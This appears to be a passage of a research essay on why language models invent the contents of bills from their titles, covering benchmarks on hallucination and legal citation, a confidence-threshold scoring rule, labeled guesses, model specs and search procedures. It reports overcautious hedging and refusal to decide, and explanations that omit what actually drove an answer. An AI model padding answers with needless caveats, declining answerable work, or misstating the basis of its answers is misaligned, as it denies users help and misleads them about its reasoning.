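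Fame by itself probably isn't the problem. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports a test of 2,925 questions about scientists that asked models to choose between candidates. Error rates were lower when at least one candidate was among the most famous 1 percent, in all eight combinations of model and setting. For DeepSeek at its low setting, the rate was about 28 percent with a famous candidate and 38 percent without. More specific associations, such as a link between a person and an institution or an award, seem to have caused the errors by overriding the condition that should have decided the answer. For legislation, the counterpart would be the link between school food and grants, which could lead a model to invent the refrigerators whether the bill was famous or obscure.

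Errors of this type are also hard to detect from a model's internal activity. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates wrong answers that rest on a strong learned association with the subject from those that don't. Existing detection methods have trouble telling the first kind from correct answers, because the model relies on the same stored associations in both cases. An invented grant for school refrigerators would probably be an error of the first kind, since it fits what the model has learned about school milk.

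### Questions that invite invention

Whether a model refuses or guesses also depends on which fact the user wants. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, looked for a reason in how models store different kinds of fact. Inside a model, each name corresponds to a long list of numbers. For some relations, such as the one between a landmark and its country, a single formula converts the numbers for almost any landmark into roughly the numbers for the right country:

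ô = Ws + b

Here s is the subject, ô is the predicted answer, W is a table of multipliers and b is a fixed adjustment. W and b are the same for every landmark. Relations that fit such a formula well are called linear. Lu and colleagues suspected that the formula would also produce a plausible country for a landmark that does not exist, so the model could name a country when it should refuse to answer.

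SyntHal is a set of questions about made-up subjects, with 200 prompts for each of 15 relations. Because the subjects don't exist, any specific answer counts as a hallucination. For example, when asked which country Tedoso Hall is in, one model answered the United States. The models tested were versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B trained to follow instructions. The more linear a relation was, the more often the models invented an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 depending on the model.

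Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the finding has limits. Each correlation rests on only 15 relations, and the researchers did not alter the models to test whether linearity causes the guessing. Some relations may just have a few very common answers, as country does, and the controls don't fully rule this out. The pattern held in two larger Mistral models, with correlations of 0.90 at 24 billion parameters and 0.58 at 123 billion. One model also invented an answer for a less linear relation, naming Golan Vekstein as chief executive of a fictional company.

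When the same models answered questions about real subjects, they were more accurate on the more linear relations. The structure that leads to false answers about unknown subjects may therefore also help models answer correctly about known ones. SyntHal does not cover legislation, but something similar could happen when a model names the agency responsible for a bill. A model that connects school food with the secretary of agriculture will usually be right, but it would give the same answer just as confidently for a bill that put another department in charge.

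*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) provides evidence for the second step, in which the question takes knowledge for granted. The researchers recombined parts of real names into 62,411 names for things that don't exist, including medical terms, legal terms and events such as the "Dock Hill miners' strike". They checked each name against a collection of more than three billion documents and dropped any that appeared there. Then they asked models either whether the thing existed or a question that assumed it did, such as what it meant or when it happened.

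Six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the full set. They treated the invented thing as real in 16.2 percent of answers when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4 percent when asked what it meant. The researchers tested 23 models, most of them on smaller subsets. The table gives results for six models on invented events, works and places, whose names are most like the title of a bill.

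| Model | Treated it as real when asked whether it exists | Treated it as real when asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.0% | 15.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium reasoning) | 3.9% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% |

The gap is widest for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI that reasons before answering. It denied the existence of nearly all the invented things when asked directly, yet described more than half of them when asked what they meant. Llama 3.1 8B shows almost no gap, but its low rates make it look somewhat better than it is, because it also tended to decline questions about common things that do exist. Training on legal text did not help in the one case that Jung and Gonen tested. SaulLM 7B, a model specialized in law, described invented legal terms as if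 they were real in 90 percent of answers, compared with 64 percent for the general model it was built from.

Unlike the invented things in these questions, a real bill exists, so a model could correctly confirm that the Whole Milk for Healthy Kids Act is real and then make up its provisions. The results are still relevant because Jung and Gonen also tested real things that appeared no more than 15 times in their document collection, and most bills are presumably closer to these than to common things. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject area, how often models held back on invented things had a correlation of 0.78 with how often they held back on rare real things, but only 0.31 with how often they did so on common ones.

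A model sometimes replaced an invented term with a similar real one, without saying so, and described that instead. Jung and Gonen excluded these swaps from their measure because they couldn't tell whether the description was false, so the study probably misses an error that matters a great deal for legislation. Many bills have nearly the same name, so a model could easily make this swap and give the user an accurate account of the wrong bill. The researchers also closely read 64 answers that held back and found that 11 contained a false statement about something related. Mistral 7B, for example, wrote that it knew of no well-known "Delta Air train crash" and then described a collision at Los Angeles airport that never took place.

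Asking a model to check the question first may not help much if the false assumption is less obvious than an invented name. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 1,000 questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. The models answered the flawed questions as fluently as the sound ones. When the researchers asked whether a question was sound, even the best models usually answered yes. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the flawed ones 0.84, so its scores did little to distinguish them.

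### Real laws with the wrong contents

Reports of AI errors in law often concern statutes or court cases that do not exist. When a user asks about a bill by title, they have already supplied a real name, so the model is more likely to misdescribe a real measure than to invent one. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a test of AI systems that do legal work, treats these as separate categories of error and illustrates both with the Chinese Civil Code. A citation to Article 1300 is an invented source, because the code has only 1,260 articles. The example of a false description is the claim that Article 1062, which covers a couple's joint property, governs their joint debts.

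Misdescription was far more common than invention in a large test on Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) put 1,042 questions to 15 models without internet access, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. For 350 of the questions that called for a written answer, the researchers classified all 5,140 of the models' citations to numbered laws, articles or rulings. Of these, 53.2 percent were correct, 45.2 percent named a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6 percent named a provision that did not exist.

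Models varied widely around the average. GPT-5.4 cited the right provision 90.3 percent of the time, and Nemotron 49B, an open-weight model from Nvidia, only 23.1 percent. Invented provisions came mostly from the weakest models, at rates of 5.8 percent for Amazon's Nova Lite and 4.9 percent for Nemotron. The best models in *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, almost never cited a section that didn't exist. An assistant that cites only existing laws may still be wrong about what they contain.

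GPT-5.4 also classified the answers, including its own, so its high score calls for some caution. But a legal expert and two students checked a sample without knowing which model had written each answer. They agreed with GPT-5.4 in 91 percent of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation, and in that sample it never flagged an answer that had no such error. The instructions may have made errors more likely, because they told each model to act as an expert in Colombian law and to base its answer on a legal source. A casual question about a bill creates less pressure to cite an article.

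The models did worst where the answer was one exact fact. Four of the ten hardest written questions asked which article of a 2022 statute on conciliation covered a given matter, and the models averaged 0.09 or 0.10 out of 1 on each. They averaged 0.51 when asked to explain the difference between two legal concepts. This fits what Kalai and colleagues expect, that arbitrary details are the hardest to learn.

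Different models also tended to make the same mistakes. On the multiple-choice questions, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84 percent of these questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 91 percent. If two assistants give a user the same answer about a bill, they may therefore be making the same mistake.

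A model seems much more likely to guess about a law when people have written little about it. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Super 120B on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is widely discussed online, and Saudi Arabia's more recent Personal Data Protection Law. Some questions were traps that asked for an article on a matter no article covers, and the instructions always allowed the answers "no such article" and "unsure". Across 118 responses to the traps, the models correctly declined to name an article 89.3 percent of the time for the GDPR and 50.0 percent for the Saudi law.

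The three models correctly answered 94 to 100 percent of ordinary questions about which article governs a subject in the GDPR, but only 7 to 40 percent of those about the Saudi law. Asking in Arabic or in English made no consistent difference, so the problem seems to be limited knowledge of the law rather than the language of the question. When asked to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the models gave 0.8 or higher for 91 percent of the citations they made up.

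The study is small. Because of limits on free accounts, Alrajeh collected only 372 of 720 planned responses, just 55 of them from Gemini. One researcher checked all the reference answers. But the gap between the two laws is large and appears in all three models. That is also worrying for bills, because a model is apparently more likely to name a provision of a law it knows poorly than of one it knows well. The results on the GDPR traps suggest that a model that knows a law well also knows what the law leaves out.

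Some of the wrong answers look like the typical provision of the third step. The models kept citing a few articles of the Saudi law whatever the question was about. They wrongly cited Article 13, on the duty to inform people about the use of their data, 12 times, and Article 7, on consent, 10 times. Both are standard subjects for a data protection law, much as grants are for a bill on school meals. The models also attributed to the law deadlines that appear only in the regulations made under it, in six of nine responses to questions designed to test this. The wrong answers stayed within the Saudi law's own numbering and did not borrow numbers from the GDPR, even for rights whose GDPR article numbers are well known. Of the wrong answers to answerable questions, 40 percent were within three articles of the right one, where a reader without the text is least likely to notice the error.

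## How confident an answer drawn from a title can be

Suppose someone asks what the Safer Ferries Act, an imaginary bill, does. A typical answer from an assistant that knows only the title is that the act tightens safety rules by requiring the Coast Guard to inspect passenger ferries every six months. This answer claims that the act exists, that it concerns ferry safety, that it makes the rules stricter, that it works through inspections, that these take place every six months, and that all this is already law. The title is decent evidence for the first two claims and no evidence for the last two, so no single level of confidence suits the whole answer.

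### How confidence falls as claims are joined

The safest claim is usually that the bill exists, because the user has named it, though people misremember names and bills often share them. Claims about its status are among the least safe, because the title doesn't show it and general statistics are a poor substitute for a record. Few bills become law, but people tend to ask about bills they have seen in the news, and those have probably passed far more often than the rest. A guess that such a bill hasn't passed is therefore probably less reliable than the overall rate suggests.

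The other four claims depend on one another. The table gives each an illustrative chance of being right.

| Claim | Chance of being right if the claims above it are right | Chance that everything so far is right |
|---|---|---|
| Policy area: ferry safety | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Direction: stricter rules | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Mechanism: Coast Guard inspections | 0.4 | 0.252 |
| Figures: every six months | 0.1 | 0.025 |

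In symbols, with the vertical bar read as "given":

P(all four) = P(area) × P(direction | area) × P(mechanism | area, direction) × P(figures | area, direction, mechanism) = 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1 ≈ 0.025

An assistant that is quite sure of the subject therefore has about one chance in forty of getting the full description right. The conditions matter because mistakes tend to occur together. If the bill was actually about the pay of ferry crews, the guess about inspections would almost certainly be wrong too. Multiplying the numbers in the right-hand column as if they were independent would give about 0.004 and count the same risk several times.

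The numbers depend on the title. A plainly descriptive title might justify a confidence of 0.8 about the mechanism, while a title consisting only of two surnames would justify almost no confidence in any of the four claims. We can't calculate real values from the published counts of title types, so an assistant shouldn't present numbers like these to a user as measurements.

An assistant can often be more confident in a less specific answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. If the model knows nothing about a person's birthday, an exact date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while a season has about a 1 in 4 chance. Similarly, "The bill probably deals with ferry safety" is more likely to be right than a claim that the bill requires inspections every six months.

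An answer also implies that it is reasonably complete. An assistant that said only that Kolbe's COIN Act would round cash payments would have been correct, but the user would not have learned about the rest of the bill. A title rarely shows whether a correct guess covers most of a bill or one section in eleven, so "at least part of it seems to be about rounding" is safer than "it rounds cash payments".

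### When a claim is worth making

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests that works equally well for a single claim. The examiner picks a threshold, t, between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the average score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Putting both terms over 1 − t and cancelling the two copies of pt gives the right-hand side. Since 1 − t is positive, the score is above zero only when p is greater than t. Abstaining always scores zero, so answering scores higher than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

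With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An assistant with a 0.6 chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6, so it should abstain, even though it is more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues print the penalty at this threshold as 2, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds, so an assistant with a 0.7 chance of being right would answer when it should abstain.

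On an exam that doesn't penalize wrong answers, the threshold t is zero, and a guess can raise the score but never lower it. The next table applies higher thresholds to descriptions of the Safer Ferries Act. Each description counts as one answer and is wrong if any part of it is wrong.

| What the assistant asserts | Chance of being right | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 | Score at t = 0.9 |
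|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy area | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Area and direction | 0.63 | 0.26 | −0.48 | −2.70 |
| Area, direction and mechanism | 0.252 | −0.50 | −1.99 | −6.48 |
| All four, with figures | 0.025 | −0.95 | −2.90 | −8.75 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the assistant can name both the subject and the direction, although naming the subject alone scores higher. At 0.75 it should name only the subject, and at 0.9 it gains nothing by naming even the subject. It shouldn't assert the inspections at any of these thresholds.

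### How the threshold depends on the user

The right threshold, t, depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer is c times as bad as a right one is good, then t = c/(1 + c). Someone merely curious about a headline might lose about as much from a wrong answer as they would gain from a right one, so c is 1 and t is 0.5. For someone deciding whether to vote for the bill's sponsor, c might be 3 and t 0.75. A ferry operator trying to comply with the law could be fined or pay for unnecessary work because of a wrong answer, so c might be 9 or more, and t at least 0.9.

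These values are judgments. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical for tests because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They suggest that examiners state a threshold in the instructions, even a somewhat arbitrary one, so that every model is graded by the same known rule.

People rarely say how confident they need an answer to be, but their questions often show what is at stake. "What's this Common Cents thing?" and "Do I have to round my customers' change now?" concern the same law, but a shopkeeper who asks the second question will act on the reply, so a wrong answer does more harm. If nothing in the conversation indicates the stakes, an assistant could reasonably set a low confidence threshold for the law's subject and a high one for duties, dates and legal status, since people act on those.

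The rule leaves out two things that matter for legislation. It applies the same penalty to every wrong answer, but telling a ferry operator that no inspection is due, when one is, may do far more harm than the opposite mistake. It also gives abstention no value, although "I don't know, but Congress.gov has the bill" has some value if the user can easily find the text. If abstaining is worth a points, answering is better only when p exceeds (a + c)/(1 + c). For the curious reader, an abstention worth half a right answer would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75.

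### Putting the uncertainty into words

An assistant can also offer a guess and label it as one. Suppose that, for the voter with a threshold of 0.75, a labeled guess earns 0.5 points when right, because the voter still has to check it. When wrong, it loses 0.5 points instead of 3, because the voter knew not to rely on it. A labeled guess would then gain points on average whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong. The assistant could offer the direction of the Safer Ferries Act, at 0.63, as a guess but not as a fact. This only works if the label is worded so that it makes the voter more careful.

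| Type of answer | Wording |
|---|---|
| Flat assertion | "The act tightens ferry safety by requiring the Coast Guard to inspect passenger ferries every six months." |
| Vague hedge | "The act appears to tighten ferry safety, possibly through Coast Guard inspections around every six months, though details may vary." |
| Labeled inference | "The name suggests stricter safety rules for ferries. I have not seen the text, so I don't know how it would do that or whether it has passed." |

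The vague hedge contains all the same inventions as the flat assertion, though it sounds more modest. It applies the same mild doubt to the direction, which is probably right, and to the figure, which is almost certainly wrong, so the reader can't tell which to ignore. "Appears to" implies that the assistant has looked at something. "Details may vary" suggests that the bill's contents are uncertain, when the assistant just doesn't know them. The reader may also forget the qualifying words and still remember the claim about inspections every six months.

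The reader can see from the labeled inference what the evidence is and what is missing. The inference also leaves out the inspections. Saying "I'm not sure whether it requires inspections every six months" would technically be an abstention, but it would still suggest an invented provision to the reader.

The assistant must also be accurate about where its answer came from. A model that learned about a similar bill from an earlier Congress might write "the name suggests" when its answer actually came from the older bill. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a model's explanation can omit what actually determined its answer. If the assistant seems to have information from training, it should say something like, "I may be thinking of an earlier bill with this name." A figure such as "63 percent" looks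 more exact than "suggests", but it means little unless someone has checked how often the assistant is right when it gives that figure.

### Whether a model's confidence is reliable

The threshold rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. If an assistant puts its chance of being right at 0.9 when the true figure is 0.6, it will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer.

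Training can make these estimates worse. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the probabilities the model gave the options closely matched how often they were right. The match was poorer after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the responses they want. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the test measured its internal probabilities, not the confidence it expressed in words.

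The models in Alrajeh's test stated high confidence in most of the citations they made up. Pavlíček and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that strong models are poor at declining to answer unanswerable questions and that their stated confidence is unreliable.

Pavlíček and colleagues' own experiment is somewhat more encouraging. They gave four open-weight models 300 real claims that fact-checking organizations had investigated. The models could answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information". In one condition, the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. An assistant is in a similar position when its search finds only pages about other bills. The models, and a procedure in which several models proposed and checked findings, still reached a verdict on 7 to 14 percent of the claims. The researchers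 don't count all of these verdicts as errors, because a model may have learned the answer in training.

The models therefore declined to judge most of the claims they had no evidence for. But they could choose "not enough information" from a list of four answers, and a casual question about a bill doesn't include a list like that.

An assistant can roughly check its confidence by drafting several answers before it replies. Kalai and colleagues mention research that detects fabrications by looking for inconsistent answers to related questions. If the assistant drafts three answers about the Safer Ferries Act and describes inspections in one, grants in another and crew training in the third, it is clearly guessing. Agreement between drafts is weaker evidence that it knows what the Act contains, since it could guess the same typical provision each time.

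Because an assistant's stated confidence is so unreliable, there is a good case for labeling its answer by whether it has seen the bill's text. It should be able to tell whether the text is in the conversation much more reliably than it can estimate its chance of being right. "I have not seen the text" is therefore more useful than "I'm fairly confident", provided the assistant says it whenever it applies, even when the guess seems obvious.

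### How readers respond to doubt

The research on readers that Pavlíček and colleagues summarize comes from fact-checking. In one study, people who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than people who saw none, and passages from sources were a safer aid. In another, fact checks written by a language model did not help readers tell true headlines from false ones. Statements of uncertainty in the model's output also affected readers' judgments, so they aren't necessarily neutral.

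Neither study tested answers about bills, and how much the phrase "the name suggests" reduces a reader's reliance on a guess is still unknown. The 0.5-point penalty for a wrong labeled guess could easily be too low. If readers treated the label as a formality, the penalty would approach the full 3 points and the guess would no longer be worth making.

Stating the evidence has better support. According to the same summary, professional fact-checkers want automated explanations to identify the evidence behind a verdict and anything that is uncertain or missing. The labeled inference about the ferry bill identifies both in two sentences, while the vague hedge identifies neither.

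### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026), OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. By that standard, an assistant that knows only the name of the Safer Ferries Act should say so.

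An update two months earlier is even more relevant to legislation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for August 18, 2026, mention clearer guidance on "false or unsupported premises" and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A user who asks how often the Safer Ferries Act requires inspections assumes that it requires them. An assistant that knows only the title has no evidence for that assumption and should say so first.

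The principles in the Spec don't all carry the same weight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that users can explicitly override a "user-level" principle, while a "guideline" is a weak default that can give way without an explicit request. In the February 2025 version, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, "Do not lie" was a user-level principle and "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline. A request for a crisp one-page memo might therefore have been enough to remove the caveats, but not to permit invented inspections. If the assistant knew only the bill's title, a memo without caveats or inventions would be very short.

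General principles also don't settle the hard cases. OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in the October 2025 version that its overall goals were too broad to dictate specific actions in complex situations where the goals might conflict. Mowshowitz complains that many examples in the latest version have obvious answers, and so don't teach a model what to do when the answer is difficult. A suggestive title is one such difficult case, because a guess could help the user or mislead them.

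Anthropic has a similar document for its model Claude, which it calls a constitution. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) describes the January 2026 update as part of an effort to train Claude to reason about values and exercise judgment, not just follow guardrails. Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. For a question about an unfamiliar bill, the two approaches may well lead to the same answer. A rule against presenting guesses as facts would require the assistant to label its answer as a guess, and an honest person who had seen only the title would probably do the same.

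Documents like OpenAI's Spec are not evidence of how an assistant will behave. OpenAI said in March 2026 that the Spec was a target, not a claim that its models already met it perfectly.

### Objections to labeled guesses

One objection is that constant hedging makes an assistant useless, because readers learn to skip the warnings, including the few that matter. OpenAI evidently thought its models had this problem. Its release notes for March 3, 2026, describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that cut unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. The update also cut "overly declarative phrasing", so excessive caution was not the only complaint.

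Caution can also reduce the number of right answers without making the answers a model does give more reliable. When Pavlíček and colleagues supplied the relevant evidence, a 9-billion-parameter model gave the right verdict on 186 of the 300 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family got 156 right. The larger models declined to decide far more often and were no more accurate when they did decide.

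The scoring rule also favors answering over abstaining. An assistant that always abstains scores zero, while one that names the subject of the ferry bill scores 0.6 on average at a threshold of 0.75. The objection is therefore a good one against blanket hedging but much weaker against the labeled inference, which takes 28 words and includes only one statement of what the assistant doesn't know. When the assistant has the text, it should state the provisions plainly, without a warning.

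Other critics might say that even a labeled guess spreads the message of a sponsor who chose the title to win support. A user who repeats the assistant's answer to a friend may well leave out "the name suggests". The friend then hears the sponsor's message as a fact about the bill, apparently endorsed by an AI system. This also fits poorly with human agency, another of the Spec's values, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

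Repeating a title the user already knows does little harm, but the assistant risks being wrong when it turns the title into a claim about the bill. "The name suggests that it deals with ferry safety" gives only the subject, while "the name suggests that it will make ferries safer" repeats the sponsor's promise. Even "stricter safety rules", the wording in the table, goes further than the subject and would be wrong if the bill only paid for new lifeboats.

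When a bill has a promotional title, the assistant should usually state only the bill's subject. Even an honestly labeled guess about the SAFE Act on gun access could have got the direction backwards. The chance of guessing the direction correctly from such a title may be no better than even, and at those odds a labeled guess gains nothing on the illustrative scores. With a title like "Justice for All", even the subject is doubtful, and the most accurate answer is that the assistant can't tell from the name what the bill does.

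## When to look the bill up and how to find the right one

With search, an assistant can read the bill instead of giving a labeled guess. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how likely the model's memory is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how much time and money the lookup takes.

The scoring behind the threshold rule shows how these fit together. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points. Let p be the chance of being right from memory, q the chance of being right after reading the record, and k the cost of the lookup in points. Answering from memory scores p − (1 − p)c on average, and looking the bill up first scores q − (1 − q)c − k. The lookup comes out ahead when

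(q − p)(1 + c) > k

Suppose an assistant has a 0.9 chance of being right from memory and a 0.98 chance after checking the record. For someone curious about a headline, with c at 1, the lookup is worth 0.08 × 2, or 0.16 points. For a shopkeeper who will act on the answer, with c at 9, it is worth 0.8 points, nearly as much as a right answer. An assistant that is 90 percent sure should therefore still look the law up for the shopkeeper unless searching takes a great deal of time or effort. If its memory is so poor that it would otherwise abstain, scoring zero, the lookup is worth q − (1 − q)c, which is 0.96 points for the curious reader and 0.8 for the shopkeeper.

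The estimate of p also has to allow for changes since the training cutoff. It is roughly the chance that the model's memory was right at the cutoff, multiplied by the chance that nothing relevant has changed since. A model might have a 0.95 chance of correctly recalling S. 222, the whole milk bill, as Senator Marshall introduced it. If there is an even chance that Congress has since changed the text, the model's chance of answering correctly about the current version is about 0.48.

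Bills go out of date much faster than established statutes. *NitiBench+*, the test on Thai law, includes a check of an older test that the same researchers built on the statutes of 2024. Two years later, 2.3 percent of the older test's citations pointed to text that no longer matched the law. By contrast, S. 222 had a substitute text less than six months after its introduction.

### Why familiarity is a poor trigger

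The simplest approach is to let the model decide whether to search, which it does when it seems to lack the answer. This works badly for obscure bills, because a model that has often processed a bill's title may treat the whole bill as familiar.

Familiarity with a bill also doesn't indicate whether the model's knowledge is current. If a committee replaces the bill's text after the model is trained, the old version will seem just as familiar. Asking the model how confident it is doesn't solve this, because its stated confidence is also unreliable. An assistant that searches only when it is unsure will therefore tend to skip some of the searches it needs most.

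### Memory and search compared

*NitiBench+* shows how much searching helps when a model can choose whether to search. The full benchmark has 1,670 cases from three Thai courts in 17 areas of law. A model reads the facts and date of a case, then says how the court should decide, for what reasons and under which sections. Three AI judges grade each answer from 0 to 10 on the Thai bar examiners' rubric, and the median is the final score.

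The researchers ran 33 models on 500 unpublished cases. The models answered first from memory, then with a tool that searched the law in force on the date of the case, and then with a prompt that included the sections the court had relied on. The table shows some of the results as of November 13, 2026.

| Model | From memory | With search | With the court's sections | Searches per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
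| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 | 8.04 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 6.63 | 7.53 | 7.58 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 | 7.69 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 | 6.38 | 17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.49 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.66 | 4.57 | 5.16 | 3.4 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal | 1.18 | 0.87 | 1.92 | 0 |

The search tool raised the scores of 27 models by between 0.21 and 2.60 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive open-weight model, gained the most, and with search it scored slightly higher than the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 did from memory (6.25). Eleven of the 13 proprietary models gained between 0.36 and 1.37 points, less than the open-weight models that searched most, because the proprietary models already knew more Thai law. Two weaker open-weight models that searched only one to three times per case gained the least. Beyond a certain point, more searching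 made no difference. Gemini 4 Hydrogen searched five times as often as Claude Fable 5.1 but scored lower.

Six models did slightly worse with the tool than without it. Four of them never used it, and a fifth used it in about a third of cases. The sixth, Pathumma 8B Think, searched 2.8 times per case but apparently couldn't use what it found.

The researchers also checked whether the sections that models cited from memory exist. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. At the other extreme, 53 percent of the citations from Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open-weight model, were to laws or sections that don't exist. Across all 33 models, about four in five of the invented citations named a law that isn't in the statute book, and the rest were to nonexistent sections of real laws.

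This check measures only whether a cited section exists, so a model can have a near-zero rate of invented sections and still cite real ones for rules they don't contain. A separate measure scores from 0 to 1 how closely the cited sections match those the court relied on, and no model scored above about 0.60 from memory. Some mismatches are harmless, since a model may cite related law that the court didn't need.

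The best models' scores from memory probably also overstate how well they would recall a bill. Thai courts have applied the main codes for decades, and lawyers have written about them at length. Far less has been written about a bill that stalled in committee.

### A fixed rule for named bills

A developer could instead instruct the assistant to search whenever someone names a bill or an act and asks what it does, even if the name is familiar. The assistant would then need to recognize a name in the question, which is much easier than recognizing a gap in its own memory. The developer could also check the logs to see whether the assistant had followed the rule.

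*NitiBench+* gives some reason not to rely on a model's search habits. OpenThai 2.0 Legal is a version of Nemotron 3 Nano Omni with further training on Thai legal text. The original model made 2.9 searches per case, while the legal version made none and scored 0.58 points lower in the search condition. Another legal model, GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, searched more than the model it came from and gained 0.63 points with the tool, although it did slightly worse from memory. Further training can evidently strengthen or remove the habit of searching, regardless of its effect on the model's knowledge of law.

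Searching is also cheap. A case in the search condition cost 2.4 cents with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 13 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol and $1.74 with Claude Fable 5.2, the most expensive. These were court cases that required long legal reasoning, so finding a single bill should usually cost less.

A fixed rule of looking up the bill may be worthwhile even for famous laws, because courts and legislatures change those too. A strong model can explain the Defense of Marriage Act without help, and Claude Fable 5.1 gained only 0.38 points from searching Thai law, but a small gain in accuracy may still be worth a few seconds to someone who will act on the answer. A sensible rule would have exceptions for when the lookup adds nothing, such as when the user has pasted the text, asks only about the name, or mentions the bill in passing.

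A more serious problem is that an assistant can follow the rule and still search badly. If it reads one press release and stops, it may state the sponsor's claims more confidently than if it had seen only the title. The researchers also let every model decide when to search, so their results don't show how a fixed rule would compare. The case for the rule is inferred from the weakness of the alternative, and it depends on how the assistant searches.

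### Finding the right bill

Legislative databases work best for people who already know a bill's details. *No Longer Scraping By*, an issue of the congressional newsletter First Branch Forecast, reports Representative Norma Torres's complaint that official listings go by exact title or bill number, while most people search by subject. A popular short name can be worse than no name, because it leads to several measures at once.

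"SAFE Act" can refer to several different measures. New York's Secure Ammunition and Firearms Enforcement Act is a 2013 state law that tightened gun control. The Secure Access to Firearms Enhancement Act was a bill in Congress with roughly the opposite aim. Congress has also considered the Save America's Forgotten Equines Act, which would ban the slaughter of horses for human consumption. An assistant that used the first search result could accurately summarize the wrong SAFE Act. If the user had asked about one gun measure and the summary described the other, the user would have no way to notice.

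The following procedure reduces that risk. The example is a shopkeeper who asks, "Do I have to round my customers' change under the Common Cents Act?"

1. **Settle the jurisdiction and session.** The shopkeeper's currency and wording suggest the United States, and "have to" suggests a law in force. If the conversation leaves the country or state open, as a question about the SAFE Act might, the assistant should ask or say which it has assumed. For a federal bill it also needs to know which Congress.
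2. **Separate bills that share the name.** The Congress of 2025–26 had at least two Common Cents Acts. H.R. 3074 would have required rounding, while H.R. 10167, which became law, permits it. The session doesn't distinguish them, so the assistant should list every match with its number, date and sponsor, and compare these with what the user has said.
3. **Open the official record.** For a federal bill this means Congress.gov or GovInfo. The assistant should go to the page for the number it has chosen and not rely on the extract that a search engine displays, which may come from a page about the other bill.
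4. **Pick the version that fits the question.** Someone asking about present duties needs the enacted text. Someone asking what a senator voted for needs the text that was before the Senate on the day of the vote.
5. **Read the operative sections.** These include definitions, exceptions and the date on which the law takes effect. Many bills work by deleting and inserting words in an older statute, so the assistant often has to open that statute too.
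6. **Check the status and its date.** A bill can advance, or a new law can amend an old one, after the page the assistant has found was last updated. If the record is weeks old, the answer should give its date.

The answer to the shopkeeper's question depends on the second step. Even an assistant that read H.R. 3074 correctly would wrongly say that the law requires rounding.

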